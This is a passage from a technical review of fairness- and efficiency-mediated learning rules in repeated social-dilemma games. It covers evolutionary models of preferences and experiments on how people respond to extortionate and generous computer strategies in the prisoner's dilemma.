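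The stag hunt with payoffs (4, 0, 3, 2) has the same trap. The other stag hunt doesn't, so the trap can't explain why 10% of runs there miss the best outcome. Two FMTL learners also sometimes miss the best outcome in stag hunts.

The remaining 2% in the snowdrift game with payoffs (3, 0, 4, −1) are partly due to the stopping rule. Alternation isn't a rest point in this game, but pairs can take longer to leave it than the rule allows, and some were still alternating when the simulation ended.

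### Replacing one of the two objectives

McAvoy and colleagues tested whether FMTL needs both objectives by comparing it with learners that pursue only one of them and with a third rule. Each learner again played against a selfish learner in the running example.

The third rule, fairness-mediated selfish learning, keeps the switch but replaces the joint payoff with X's own payoff. X again computes ω from the current gap, with σ = 0.1. With probability ω, it accepts a nearby strategy only if π_X rises, and with probability 1 − ω, only if |π_X − π_Y| falls. Most runs still involved a lot of defection, and the results resembled those of two selfish learners.

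At mutual defection, the gap is zero and ω is 1, so this learner considers only its own payoff and rejects the first step that FMTL accepts. Away from mutual defection, both objectives still favour defecting whenever X is behind, including when Y has cut back on cooperation to get ahead, because cooperating less raises X's payoff and narrows the gap.

This rule's failure shows that a learner must not only switch to fairness when payoffs diverge but also be free to lower its own payoff when payoffs are equal. McAvoy and colleagues report these tests only for the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The joint-payoff objective may matter less in the hero game, where selfish pairs already divide the roles efficiently but receive unequal payoffs.

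### Switching compared with a fixed sum

A learner could also add the two objectives together and always maximise

W = π_X + π_Y − k|π_X − π_Y|

where k ≥ 0 is a fixed weight on fairness. With k = 1, this is twice the maximin objective.

In the running example, no value of k reproduces FMTL's behavior against a defector. If Y always defects and X cooperates in a share x of rounds, the joint payoff is x and the gap is 3x, so W = (1 − 3k)x. When k is below 1/3, X cooperates more and more until it does so in every round and Y exploits it fully. X never starts cooperating if k is above 1/3. FMTL starts cooperating because the gap is zero at mutual defection, then cuts back when the gap grows.

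A fixed objective can combine these two responses if its penalty grows faster than the gap. With a penalty of k(π_X − π_Y)², W would be x − 9kx², which is highest at x = 1/(18k). With k = 1.4, X would cooperate with the defector in about 4% of rounds. X could settle there, whereas FMTL continues to move back and forth. If X settled, its unused entries would stop drifting, perhaps before they gave Y a reason to cooperate.

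This comparison involves only one opponent and does not show which approach would do better from random starting strategies. McAvoy and colleagues did not test FMTL against a fixed sum of efficiency and fairness. They cite work in which fixed weighted sums of both players' payoffs improved results in stag hunts, and they describe FMTL as perhaps one of many rules that can outperform selfish learning.

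Researchers who train artificial agents have mostly used fixed combinations. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one utility function. For two agents with positive returns, it is

u = (α·R_self^ρ + (1 − α)·R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R_self and R_other are the agents' discounted future rewards, α is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ, which is at most 1, determines the concern for equality. With ρ = 1, this is a weighted sum of the returns. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lower of the two returns.

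With α = 1/2, the outcome (4, 1) from the asymmetric donation game is worth 2.5 at ρ = 1, 2 in the limit at ρ = 0, and 1.6 at ρ = −1. An equal split of 1.5 each is worth 1.5 for every ρ. The agent therefore prefers the unequal outcome in all three cases, but the margin shrinks as ρ falls, and for low enough ρ the agent prefers the equal split.

In the games Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this utility collected more total reward and shared it more equally than selfish agents or agents with Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. According to Wei and colleagues, altruism encouraged agents to contribute to the common good, and fairness encouraged them to do so mutually. Their results support combining the two motives but give little evidence about how best to do so, because they did not include a learner that switches objectives.

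A third approach is to adjust the weight on the other player as the game proceeds. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), an agent decides how to distribute rewards by comparing what its co-player just did with what it expected. In a simplified two-player version, the weight is

w = (reward received − reward expected)/(reward if the co-player cooperates − reward if it defects)

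with the agent's own action held fixed. If the agent expected cooperation with probability θ̂, the weight is 1 − θ̂ after cooperation and −θ̂ after defection. Unexpected cooperation therefore earns the co-player a large positive weight, and unexpected defection a large negative one. This weight depends on the co-player's behaviour, whereas the switch in FMTL depends on the payoff gap, whoever caused it.

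### Tuning and the information a learner needs

The results for FMTL come from a learner tuned to each game. McAvoy and colleagues tried 100 values of σ, from 0.01 to 1, in 1,000 runs each against a selfish learner, and normally kept the value that gave the FMTL learner the highest average payoff. If many values did about equally well, they chose the one with the shortest running time.

They used σ = 0.1 for the donation game, the hero game and the snowdrift game with T = 4, σ = 1 for the other two prisoner's dilemmas and the snowdrift game with T = 9, and σ = 0.01 for the stag hunt with payoffs (5, 1, 4, 2). Payoff size may explain part of this variation, since multiplying every payoff in a game by ten would require multiplying σ by ten to give the same learner. But size can't be the only reason, because the largest possible gap is 3 in both the donation game and the stag hunt with σ = 0.01.

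The authors reply that a single value, such as σ = 0.25, gives qualitatively similar results across their main examples, though not always the best possible ones. Replacing the bell-shaped formula for ω with one that falls to exactly zero beyond a certain gap made little difference, and neither did drawing the starting strategies from a distribution that favours entries near 0 and 1 instead of a uniform one. Changing the size of the search steps affected how well each rule did but never reversed the ranking of FMTL and selfish learning.

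More basically, X must judge both players' payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues reply that X, like any local searcher, only needs to know whether a change would raise its current objective.

This reply covers how X accepts a strategy but not how it chooses an objective. To find ω, X has to know roughly how large the gap is compared with σ, and it needs a common unit of payoff. Suppose X records Y's payoffs in the running example at three times their value. Mutual cooperation then looks like (1, 3), and with σ = 0.1 the apparent gap of 2 makes X pursue fairness in almost every step, so it would withhold cooperation from a partner who is already cooperating fully.

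The simulated learners also compare expected payoffs almost exactly. McAvoy and colleagues note that a larger threshold for accepting a change in strategy could represent a learner who can't distinguish small differences or who observes payoffs with noise. A player who estimates payoffs from a few rounds would sometimes misjudge both the gap between the two players' payoffs and the effect of a change in strategy.

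### One round of memory

All the learners in these simulations use memory-one strategies. These strategies are enough for mutual cooperation and for alternation, but a learning process may still have trouble finding the efficient pattern. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, compared memory-one strategies with strategies that remember two rounds. Players in a large population imitated others who earned more and sometimes tried a new random strategy instead. The players had no concern for fairness or the joint payoff.

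With 1,000 players and a 1% chance of trying a new strategy at each update, memory-one populations reached the maximum payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games, but not in most snowdrift games. Populations with two rounds of memory reached it in all four kinds of game, apart from a few random exceptions.

Players can share the roles by swapping every round or by holding the same roles for a long time before swapping. Memory-one strategies that hold their roles do better against random opponents, so they spread first. Selection then favours versions of them that no longer achieve the maximum payoff, and strategies that swap every round can't invade. Nowak calls this obstacle the "Hold-trap". With two rounds of memory, there are many stable ways to share the roles efficiently.

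The trap occurs when a lone cooperator and a lone defector earn different amounts, both higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation. The hero game with payoffs (1, 3, 2, 0) meets this condition, yet FMTL and a selfish partner reach fair alternation in more than 99% of runs with only one round of memory. Besides the players' objectives, the two settings differ in that FMTL learners keep the same partner and Nowak's players do not. Still, the comparison suggests that memory length matters less when a learner has a reason to seek an equal division of roles.

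### Learning by imitation

McAvoy and colleagues also tested whether FMTL depends on players revising their own strategies by trial and error. In a population of 100, each player could instead copy another player's strategy, with a random error of up to 0.01 in each entry of the strategy. A player X who is considering copying Y compares how each of them does against a third player, Z. If X is selfish, it compares its own payoff with Y's.

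An FMTL imitator X first computes ω from the gap between its own payoff and Z's. If X chooses efficiency, it checks whether Y and Z earn more together than X and Z do. If X chooses fairness, it checks whether Y's payoff is closer to Z's than its own is. The better Y does on the chosen objective, the more likely X is to copy Y, though copying is not certain. For example, if X chooses efficiency and Y and Z earn 1 more together than X and Z do, X copies Y with probability 0.73.

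Populations of selfish imitators did relatively poorly in the donation game. As the number of FMTL imitators rose from 0 to 100, the average payoffs of both types tended to rise, and selfish imitators did not exploit the FMTL imitators. This supports the authors' view that FMTL's benefits come from its objectives rather than from trial-and-error revision.

But imitation also lets players copy strategies that others developed with different objectives. Imitators who pursued only efficiency also improved everyone's results, although an efficiency-minded learner in a fixed pair is usually exploited. The imitation test is therefore clearer evidence for considering the joint payoff than for the need to combine it with fairness.

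FMTL might improve little on selfish imitation in the donation game when the population is large and many new strategies appear. In Nowak's simulations, selfish imitation often left donation games at low payoffs with 100 players, but it achieved full cooperation with 1,000 players and frequent new strategies. Nowak's players try entirely new strategies, whereas McAvoy and colleagues' imitators only make small copying errors.

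## Which objectives earn more in the long run

In the running example, a player with a selfish partner averages about 0.06 per round if it also learns selfishly and about 1 if it uses FMTL, even though an FMTL learner's aim is not to raise its own payoff as such. If the partner's strategy were fixed, no strategy could earn more than a selfish best response. Another objective can therefore earn more only by changing what the partner does.

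A player revises its strategy according to its objective, but whether that objective spreads, through offspring or imitation, depends on the material payoff it brings. For example, an efficiency-minded player may prefer an outcome where it earns −1 and its partner earns 2 over mutual defection, but few others will imitate it.

### A game between learning rules

McAvoy and colleagues treat the choice of a learning rule as a game of its own. Players meet a random partner, start from random strategies and get n opportunities to revise them. The number n is the learning horizon, and a_ij(n) is the average payoff that a learner with rule i then earns against one with rule j. With F for FMTL and S for selfish learning, the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 gives roughly these payoffs once learning has finished:

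| | Partner uses FMTL | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| FMTL | a_FF ≈ 1 | a_FS ≈ 1 |
| Selfish | a_SF ≈ 1 | a_SS ≈ 0.06 |

If a share x of a large population uses FMTL, the two rules earn on average

f_F = x·a_FF + (1 − x)·a_FS and f_S = x·a_SF + (1 − x)·a_SS

The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, lets a rule grow in proportion to its advantage over the population average. For two rules it reduces to

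dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_F − f_S)

With the rounded payoffs from the table, the right-hand side is 0.94x(1 − x)². FMTL then grows from 0.1% of the population to half of it in about 8 units of time, but takes another 109 to reach 99%. Its growth slows because a selfish learner surrounded by FMTL learners does about as well as they do. In the simulations, FMTL took over from a starting share of 0.1% for b between 2 and 15.

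The result depends on the learning horizon. Before any learning, random strategies give every player ½ on average, whatever its rule. For horizons below about 20 steps, the four payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Two FMTL learners do better than two selfish ones, but selfish learning earns more against either kind of partner, so it takes over. Beyond about 60 steps, FMTL takes over instead. In between, each rule does best when it is already common, and FMTL spreads only if its share exceeds

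(a_SS − a_FS)/(a_SS − a_FS + a_FF − a_SF)

Selfish learning also wins at short horizons in the other games. FMTL eventually takes over in all the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, and in the snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3), this takes about 100 steps. In the stag hunt with payoffs (5, 1, 4, 2), the two rules coexist at intermediate horizons.

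These horizons are probably too favourable to FMTL if early earnings matter. The payoff a_ij(n) depends only on the strategies players hold after n steps, so it excludes what an FMTL learner lost in earlier steps. If selection acted on total earnings, FMTL would first have to make up those losses.

### Spreading without getting ahead

In all the games that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earns at least as much on average as its FMTL partner. Selfish learning can still die out, because the replicator equation depends on what each rule earns across all its partners, not on which member of a pair earns more.

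Suppose that a_FF = 1, a_FS = 0.8, a_SF = 0.95 and a_SS = 0.06. The selfish learner earns more than the FMTL learner in every mixed pair, so it would have the advantage in a population of only two players, one of each kind. In a large population where FMTL is rare, however, almost everyone's partner is selfish, so FMTL learners average about 0.8 and selfish learners about 0.06. When FMTL is common, the averages are close to 1 and 0.95. FMTL also has the higher average at every share in between.

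Falling behind one's partner matters when selfish pairs are already efficient. In the hero game with payoffs (1, 3, 2, 0), two selfish learners reach the highest joint payoff of 5, so a_SS is 2.5. An FMTL learner and a selfish partner also earn at most 5 together, and the FMTL learner gets at most half, so a_FS can't exceed 2.5 and FMTL can't invade. FMTL does worse than selfish learning at short horizons because it takes longer to settle, and the two rules are almost equally good at long horizons. The snowdrift game with payoffs (3, 0, 9, −1) gives nearly the same result, but FMTL's average payoff stays slightly lower because a few pairs end in mutual cooperation.

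FMTL still makes the payoffs in these two games more equal, but this gives it no advantage when selection acts on average payoffs. Two selfish learners in the snowdrift game often earn 9 and 0, while alternation gives each player 4.5. If reproductive success were the square root of payoff, it would average 1.5 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, and selection would favour the equal division.

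A learner can invade an efficient selfish population only if it gets more than half of the total payoff. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The players in the paper all judge strategies by their own payoff but differ in how sensitive they are to payoff differences. A very sensitive player almost always switches to a better action and rarely to a worse one, whereas an insensitive player often switches by chance.

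In the paper's snowdrift game, a lone defector earns 1.5, a lone cooperator 0.1, and two defectors nothing. When the insensitive player is the lone cooperator, it tries defecting with probability 0.45, since it has only 0.1 to lose. The sensitive player then usually switches to cooperating. The sensitive player tries defecting with probability only 0.17 when it is the lone cooperator, so it spends more time in that role. The insensitive player earns more because it is worse at pursuing its own payoff. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the partner does, the more sensitive player earns more.

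### Preferences as commitments

Economists had already studied how objectives evolve, mostly for players who reach an equilibrium without having to learn. In the indirect evolutionary approach, players choose actions according to their preferences, and the preferences spread according to the material payoffs they produce. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* traces the approach to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari on the ultimatum game, which showed that a preference for rejecting small offers can outcompete material self-interest. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money, but proposers make larger offers when they know the responder will reject small ones. Güth's 1995 follow-up, *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied similar reasoning to players who retaliate after a harm they can no longer prevent.

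A preference of this kind works as a commitment. The argument that it can pay has four premises:

1. X acts on its preferences even when another action would give it a higher material payoff.
2. Y knows X's preferences before it chooses its own action.
3. Y's best reply to those preferences is better for X than its reply to a selfish X.
4. X gains more from Y's changed reply than it loses through its own action.

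Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show why the last premise is easy to meet. Suppose X and Y choose efforts x and y in a joint project, with payoffs

π_X = x(3 + y/2 − x) and π_Y = y(3 + x/2 − y)

Two selfish players each choose an effort of 2 and earn 4. The table shows what happens if X instead has weights (1, θ) while Y stays selfish and knows θ.

| θ | Efforts (x, y) | X's loss from its own action | X's gain from Y's reaction | X's payoff |
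|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.05 | (2.03, 2.01) | 0.001 | 0.007 | 4.006 |
| 0.25 | (2.14, 2.03) | 0.018 | 0.036 | 4.018 |
| 0.5 | (2.28, 2.07) | 0.076 | 0.078 | 4.002 |
| 1 | (2.57, 2.14) | 0.327 | 0.184 | 3.857 |

If Y kept its effort at 2, X would earn 4 − (x − 2)², so a small departure from x = 2 would reduce X's earnings very little. But Y's reaction grows in proportion to the departure. A slightly altruistic X therefore earns more than a selfish one, while an efficiency-minded X, with θ = 1, earns less.

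Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every kind of bias in a player's objective, some degree of that bias raises the player's material payoff if the opponent is unbiased and can observe the bias. Selection then does not lead the population to pure payoff maximisation. The theorem does not specify whether the useful bias is kind or hostile. If the sign of the interaction changes, so that π_X = x(3 − y/2 − x) and likewise for Y, two selfish players earn 1.44 each. An X with θ = 0.25 now earns only 1.42, because when X does less, Y does more, which harms X. A spiteful X with θ = −0.25 earns about 1.45.

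In the first version, the efforts are strategic complements, so more effort by one player makes the other want to do more. In the second, they are strategic substitutes. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) found that whether selection favours altruism or selfishness depends on this distinction. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that spite can be stable for a large set of quadratic payoff functions, the type used in these examples.

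The reasoning about small departures does not apply to a one-shot donation game, because players can't cooperate slightly more. With b = 2 and c = 1, an X with θ below 1/2 defects like a selfish player. If θ is above 1/2, X cooperates, but a selfish Y still defects, so X gains nothing by cooperating.

Players with a conditional preference can do better. With Fehr and Schmidt's utility, β = ½ and α = 0, players prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If they recognise one another and coordinate on cooperation, they earn 1 when they meet, and they defect and earn 0 against selfish players. Selfish players always earn 0, so the conditional cooperators spread. Heifetz and colleagues cite a general result by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. In symmetric games with finitely many actions, selfish preferences are not evolutionarily viable if they lead to a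 symmetric equilibrium that yields less than the best symmetric outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When preferences are hard to observe

All these gains require Y to recognise what kind of player X is. If Y can't tell, it chooses the same effort whether or not X is altruistic, so X earns less by being altruistic. In the joint project, an X with θ = 0.25 then chooses an effort of 2.125 and earns 3.984, while a selfish player earns 4. Heifetz and colleagues report that several authors, including Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, find payoff maximisation to be stable when preferences are completely unobservable. Possajennikov likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable with incomplete information.

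Recognition need not be perfect, however. Suppose Y recognises X's preferences in some encounters and takes X for a selfish player in the rest, and X knows which case it is in. With θ = 0.05, X gains on average if Y recognises it in more than about 9% of encounters. With θ = 0.25, the threshold rises to 47%, because X's loss when unrecognised grows faster with θ than its gain when recognised. Weak altruism can therefore survive with much less information than strong altruism.

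Heifetz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different bias, in which players over- or underestimate the return on their own effort. Selection does not eliminate this bias even when each player sees the other's bias with a random error of limited size. The bias also survives when players can mislead each other about it, provided that larger misrepresentations reduce their payoff more. Without that penalty, a selfish player could pass for a biased one and benefit from the other player's favourable reaction without making the sacrifice that a biased player makes.

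Torsell describes a model of the ultimatum game by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler in which a willingness to punish low offers can persist even though players know only how common each type is. The effort game with hidden preferences has no such result, so the need to recognize an opponent's type depends partly on the game.

### When similar types meet

Other-regarding preferences can also spread without recognition if players tend to meet others of their own type, for example because relatives live close together. Alger and Weibull (2013) study this case. Let r be the probability that a member of a rare type meets another member of that type. In a donation game among defectors, rare cooperators earn rb − c on average, so they spread if r is above c/b.

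The moralists described earlier give weight μ to what they would earn if the other player acted as they do. In the donation game, cooperating is worth μb − c more to a moralist than defecting, so a moralist cooperates when μb exceeds c. If μ = r, it cooperates exactly when cooperators would spread. An altruist with θ = r does the same in this game, since it cooperates when θb exceeds c.

The two motives lead to different choices in the stag hunt with payoffs (4, 0, 3, 2). Among hare hunters, rare stag hunters earn 4r and everyone else earns about 2, so hunting the stag spreads if r is above 1/2. A moralist with μ = r hunts the stag under the same condition. An altruist hunts the stag alone only if θ is above 2, so it keeps hunting hare even when r is close to 1.

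This agreement between μ and r is an instance of Alger and Weibull's central result. According to *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023), that result is that moral preferences are evolutionarily stable if their weight equals the degree of assortment, the tendency of similar types to meet.

Assortment also helps FMTL, because clusters of FMTL learners cooperate while selfish learners in clusters mostly defect against each other. McAvoy and colleagues consider networks in which each player has k neighbours and neighbours compete to fill vacant places. For weak selection, they approximate the network's effect by adjusting the table of payoffs between learning rules. With k = 4 and the rounded donation-game payoffs, a rare selfish learner among FMTL learners has an effective disadvantage of 0.47, compared with almost none in a freely mixing population.

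### Learning in place of recognition

A player X who uses FMTL changes the incentives of a selfish partner Y through its strategy. Y only has to notice which changes to its own strategy raise its payoff. Y doesn't need to know that X cares about efficiency or fairness, and the players can be matched at random.

A learning model also addresses a gap in the commitment argument, because it follows the players from their starting strategies to a particular outcome. Heifetz and colleagues note that their analysis yields no predictions for infinitely repeated games, because these have many equilibria close together. After a small change in X's preferences, the theory can't determine which equilibrium the players will move to, and different choices of equilibrium can lead to opposite conclusions.

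The payoffs that two FMTL learners reach in these games are also possible equilibrium payoffs for two selfish players. FMTL makes a good equilibrium easier to find, whereas in some commitment models the good outcome lasts only as long as players keep their unselfish preferences. However, FMTL needs a partner who keeps learning, a relationship long enough for the approach to be worthwhile, and information about both players' payoffs.

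Torsell combines learning with the indirect evolutionary approach in a bargaining game. Two players divide 10 units, and each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If the demands total at most 10, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Selfish players value only their own share. Fair-minded players value their own share minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares, which is Fehr and Schmidt's utility with α = β = ¼, applied in each round.

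Each pair plays 50 rounds using a rule called fictitious play. Players start with random beliefs about their partner's demands, update them from the partner's past demands, and choose the best reply in each round. The table shows the average total that each player earns. If a pair divided everything equally, each player would earn 250.

| | Partner is selfish | Partner is fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
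| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

A fair-minded player earns more than a selfish one against either kind of partner, so fair-mindedness takes over under any dynamics that let better-paid types grow faster. This does not require players to recognise a partner's type. Two selfish players, two fair-minded players and a mixed pair all have the same equilibria: an equal split, or an unequal split in favour of either player. The advantage therefore cannot be inferred from the equilibria alone.

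Fair-minded pairs earn more than selfish pairs because they settle on an equilibrium after about three rounds instead of six, so they lose less to incompatible demands. In mixed pairs, the fair-minded player is slow to accept the low share. About 7% of these pairs end with an unequal split that favours the fair-minded player, and only 2% with one that favours the selfish player. Unlike an FMTL learner, the fair-minded player therefore earns more on average than its selfish partner.

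Stronger inequity aversion earns even more against every partner in this game, across the five weights on inequality that Torsell tested, from 0 to 1. The advantage is small in some variants, though. When the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, the two types' earnings differ by at most one unit. Torsell also warns that inequity aversion could be harmful in other games and that the model includes only two types at a time.

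## What motives people show in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Experiments can show which objectives people have only when those objectives lead to different choices, and in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas they don't. Suppose two people cooperate in every round and each would retaliate against a defection. Continuing to cooperate then gives each of them the highest long-run payoff, maximises their joint payoff and gives them equal payoffs. Selfish, efficiency-minded and fairness-minded players would therefore all keep cooperating.

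The best reply can depend on the objective when the co-player uses a different strategy. The table shows the best replies in a long prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1).

| Co-player's strategy | Selfish | Efficiency-minded | Fairness-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defects | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
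| Extortionate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Generous | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

When two people play each other, researchers see their moves but not their strategies, so they can't tell whether someone who defects is giving up money or making the most profitable choice. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) avoided this problem in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* by pairing people with computer programs that played strategies the researchers had chosen.

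### Cooperation with extortionate and generous programs

Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds for money. The payoffs (R, S, T, P) were 30, 0, 50 and 10 cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

Each program used one of four zero-determinant strategies, which were strong and mild versions of extortion and generosity. Against an extortionate program, the student's gain over mutual defection is a third of the program's gain in the strong version and two thirds in the mild one. Against a generous program, the student's shortfall from mutual cooperation is the same fraction of the program's shortfall. The table gives the resulting payoffs per round in a long game.

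| Program | Student always cooperates (student, program) | Student always defects (student, program) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.1, 37.3 cents | 10, 10 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 25.4, 33.1 cents | 10, 10 cents |
| Mildly generous | 30, 30 cents | 15.7, 8.6 cents |
| Strongly generous | 30, 30 cents | 22.3, 6.9 cents |

A selfish student should learn to cooperate with all four programs. Compared with always defecting, full cooperation earns 9.1 cents more per round against the strong extortioner and 7.7 cents more against the strongly generous program, so a selfish student has slightly more reason to cooperate with the extortioner. A fairness-minded student should cooperate only with the generous programs, because payoffs against an extortioner are equal only if both sides always defect.

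McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data with these predictions in mind. In both strong treatments, the 16 students cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85.4% with the generous program but was only 33.3% with the extortioner. Over the whole game, cooperation averaged 70.3% with the generous program and 29.6% with the extortioner.

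Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner cost a student about 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. An efficiency-minded person would not make this sacrifice, since it lowers both payoffs.

In the mild treatments, with 14 students each, people cooperated in 64.8% of rounds with the generous program and 39.5% with the extortioner, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Fehr and Schmidt's utility also predicts a weaker effect here. For each cent a student gains by cooperating with an extortioner, the student falls another 2 cents behind in the strong treatment but only half a cent in the mild one. Cooperating therefore lowers utility if α, the weight on being behind, is above 1/2 in the strong treatment and above 2 in the mild one. Yet students cooperated only ten percentage points more often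 with the mild extortioner than with the strong one. Either many of them had an α above 2, or something other than a dislike of unequal totals held them back.

McAvoy and colleagues also simulated a learner that starts by cooperating 35% of the time and gets 100 chances to revise its strategy. A selfish learner learned to cooperate with both strong programs, while an FMTL learner learned to cooperate fully only with the generous one. The FMTL learner's pattern resembles the students' behaviour, but it is not specific to FMTL. A learner that pursues only fairness should also reach full cooperation with the generous program, because it earns more than the program until it cooperates in every round.

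### Slow learning and knowledge of the program

Hilbe and colleagues argue against the explanation that the students were selfish but had too little time to learn. They say the generous and extortionate strategies were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating, so slow learning should have affected both treatments alike.

Extortionate programs, however, are harder to learn about than generous ones. The strongly generous program always cooperates after the student cooperates, and it cooperates 36% of the time after mutual defection. The strong extortioner cooperates only 54% or 69% of the time after the student cooperates, depending on its own last move, and never after the student defects. A student who keeps defecting therefore never sees it cooperate, which could leave a selfish student stuck at defection, as in the local search described earlier.

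Random mistakes are a less plausible explanation because they would push cooperation towards 50% in both treatments. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of time directly in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They had 256 students in China play against the two strong programs, varied the length of the game, and told half of the students that they were playing a fixed computer program.

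| Rounds | Told about the program? | Cooperation with the extortioner over time | More cooperation with the generous program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | No clear trend | Yes |
| 60 | Yes | No clear trend | Yes |
| 500 | No | Fell | Yes |
| 500 | Yes | Rose | No |

In this experiment, people cooperated about equally with the extortioner and the generous program only when they knew they faced a program and also had 500 rounds. In that treatment, average cooperation was 68% with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program, and cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. McAvoy and colleagues cite the experiment for the broader claim that the difference disappears when people know they face a program.

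Slow selfish learning and fairness together fit these results better than either does alone. People needed time to find out that cooperating earned them more, and many were unwilling to accept the extortioner's terms while they thought it might be human. Slow learning alone doesn't explain why students who didn't know about the program cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds. If fairness towards another person were the only reason for holding back, knowing about the program should have removed the difference within 60 rounds.

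### Reciprocity and bargaining

People may also have reacted to their opponent's last move without comparing total payoffs. In the experiment of Hilbe and colleagues, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% after it defected. If everyone followed these two probabilities in every treatment, they would cooperate in about 33% of rounds with the strong extortioner and 65% with the strongly generous program in a long game. These are close to the actual averages of 29.6% and 70.3%.

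The same simple rule can therefore produce most of the difference between the treatments. But it would settle at these levels within a few rounds, so it doesn't explain the learning that raised cooperation in the two generous treatments combined from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten.

Reciprocity alone does not show a person's motive. A person may respond to defection by defecting because they want equal payoffs, because they resent being exploited, or because reciprocity usually raises their own payoff. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions, which suggests that fairness is at least part of the explanation.

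A selfish person might also refuse to cooperate as a bargaining tactic, since a few rounds of refusal could persuade a human opponent to offer better terms. Telling people that they face a fixed program removes this possible selfish motive as well as a concern for fairness.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), the extortioners were people, some of whom could win a €10 bonus for doing better than their partners. The partners often defected, even though they would have earned more by cooperating fully. If they were defecting to bargain for more cooperation, they failed, because the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 of the 49 rounds.

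People sometimes accept extortion. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports on groups in which one player could replace a partner. The partners of extortioners cooperated in 59% of rounds, compared with 52% in groups without an extortioner, although they earned only 16 cents per round instead of 22. The threat of replacement probably gave them a selfish reason to cooperate. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort more than an equal share but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

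### Evidence for self-interest

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, found little sign of social motives when people played each other. They analysed 278 people playing a series of repeated donation games with changing partners. Each game continued with probability 7/8 after every round, and the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At 1.5, the errors make always-defect the only equilibrium for selfish players. At the higher ratios, selfish players can also sustain cooperation.

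Afterwards, participants played a dictator game, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who had no say. In it, 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. People who gave money cooperated more often in the repeated game at a ratio of 1.5, but giving did not predict how often people cooperated at the higher ratios.

The researchers then calculated how well each strategy did against the mix of strategies people used. They compared average earnings with Fehr and Schmidt's utility (α = 2, β = 0.6). The percentages in the table are the estimated shares of players who used each strategy.

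| b/c | Best strategy for money | Best strategy with inequity aversion | Always defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Always-defect (29%) | Always-defect (29%) | 29% |
| 2 | Suspicious tit-for-tat (0%) | Suspicious tit-for-tat (0%) | 17% |
| 2.5 | Two-tits-for-two-tats (11%) | Suspicious tit-for-tat (5%) | 14% |
| 4 | Tit-for-two-tats (20%) | Suspicious tit-for-tat (0%) | 23% |

Suspicious tit-for-tat starts with defection and then copies the partner. The other two strategies are more lenient because they retaliate only after two defections in a row. Leniency is profitable in a game with errors, but it sometimes leaves a player far behind a defector, which an inequity-averse player dislikes. Since many people used lenient strategies and hardly anyone used suspicious tit-for-tat, Dreber and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion explains the data no better than self-interest.

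Several strategies were so close in earnings that a selfish player had little reason to prefer one of them. At a ratio of 2, the most profitable strategy had an estimated share of zero, while 46% of players used lenient versions of grim trigger that earned about 2% less.

Neither motive explains why so many people always defected at the higher ratios. At a ratio of 4, they earned almost 30% less than players who used tit-for-two-tats. Dreber and colleagues suspect incomplete learning, because someone who expects everyone to defect will also defect, and the errors make it hard to discover that others would have cooperated in return.

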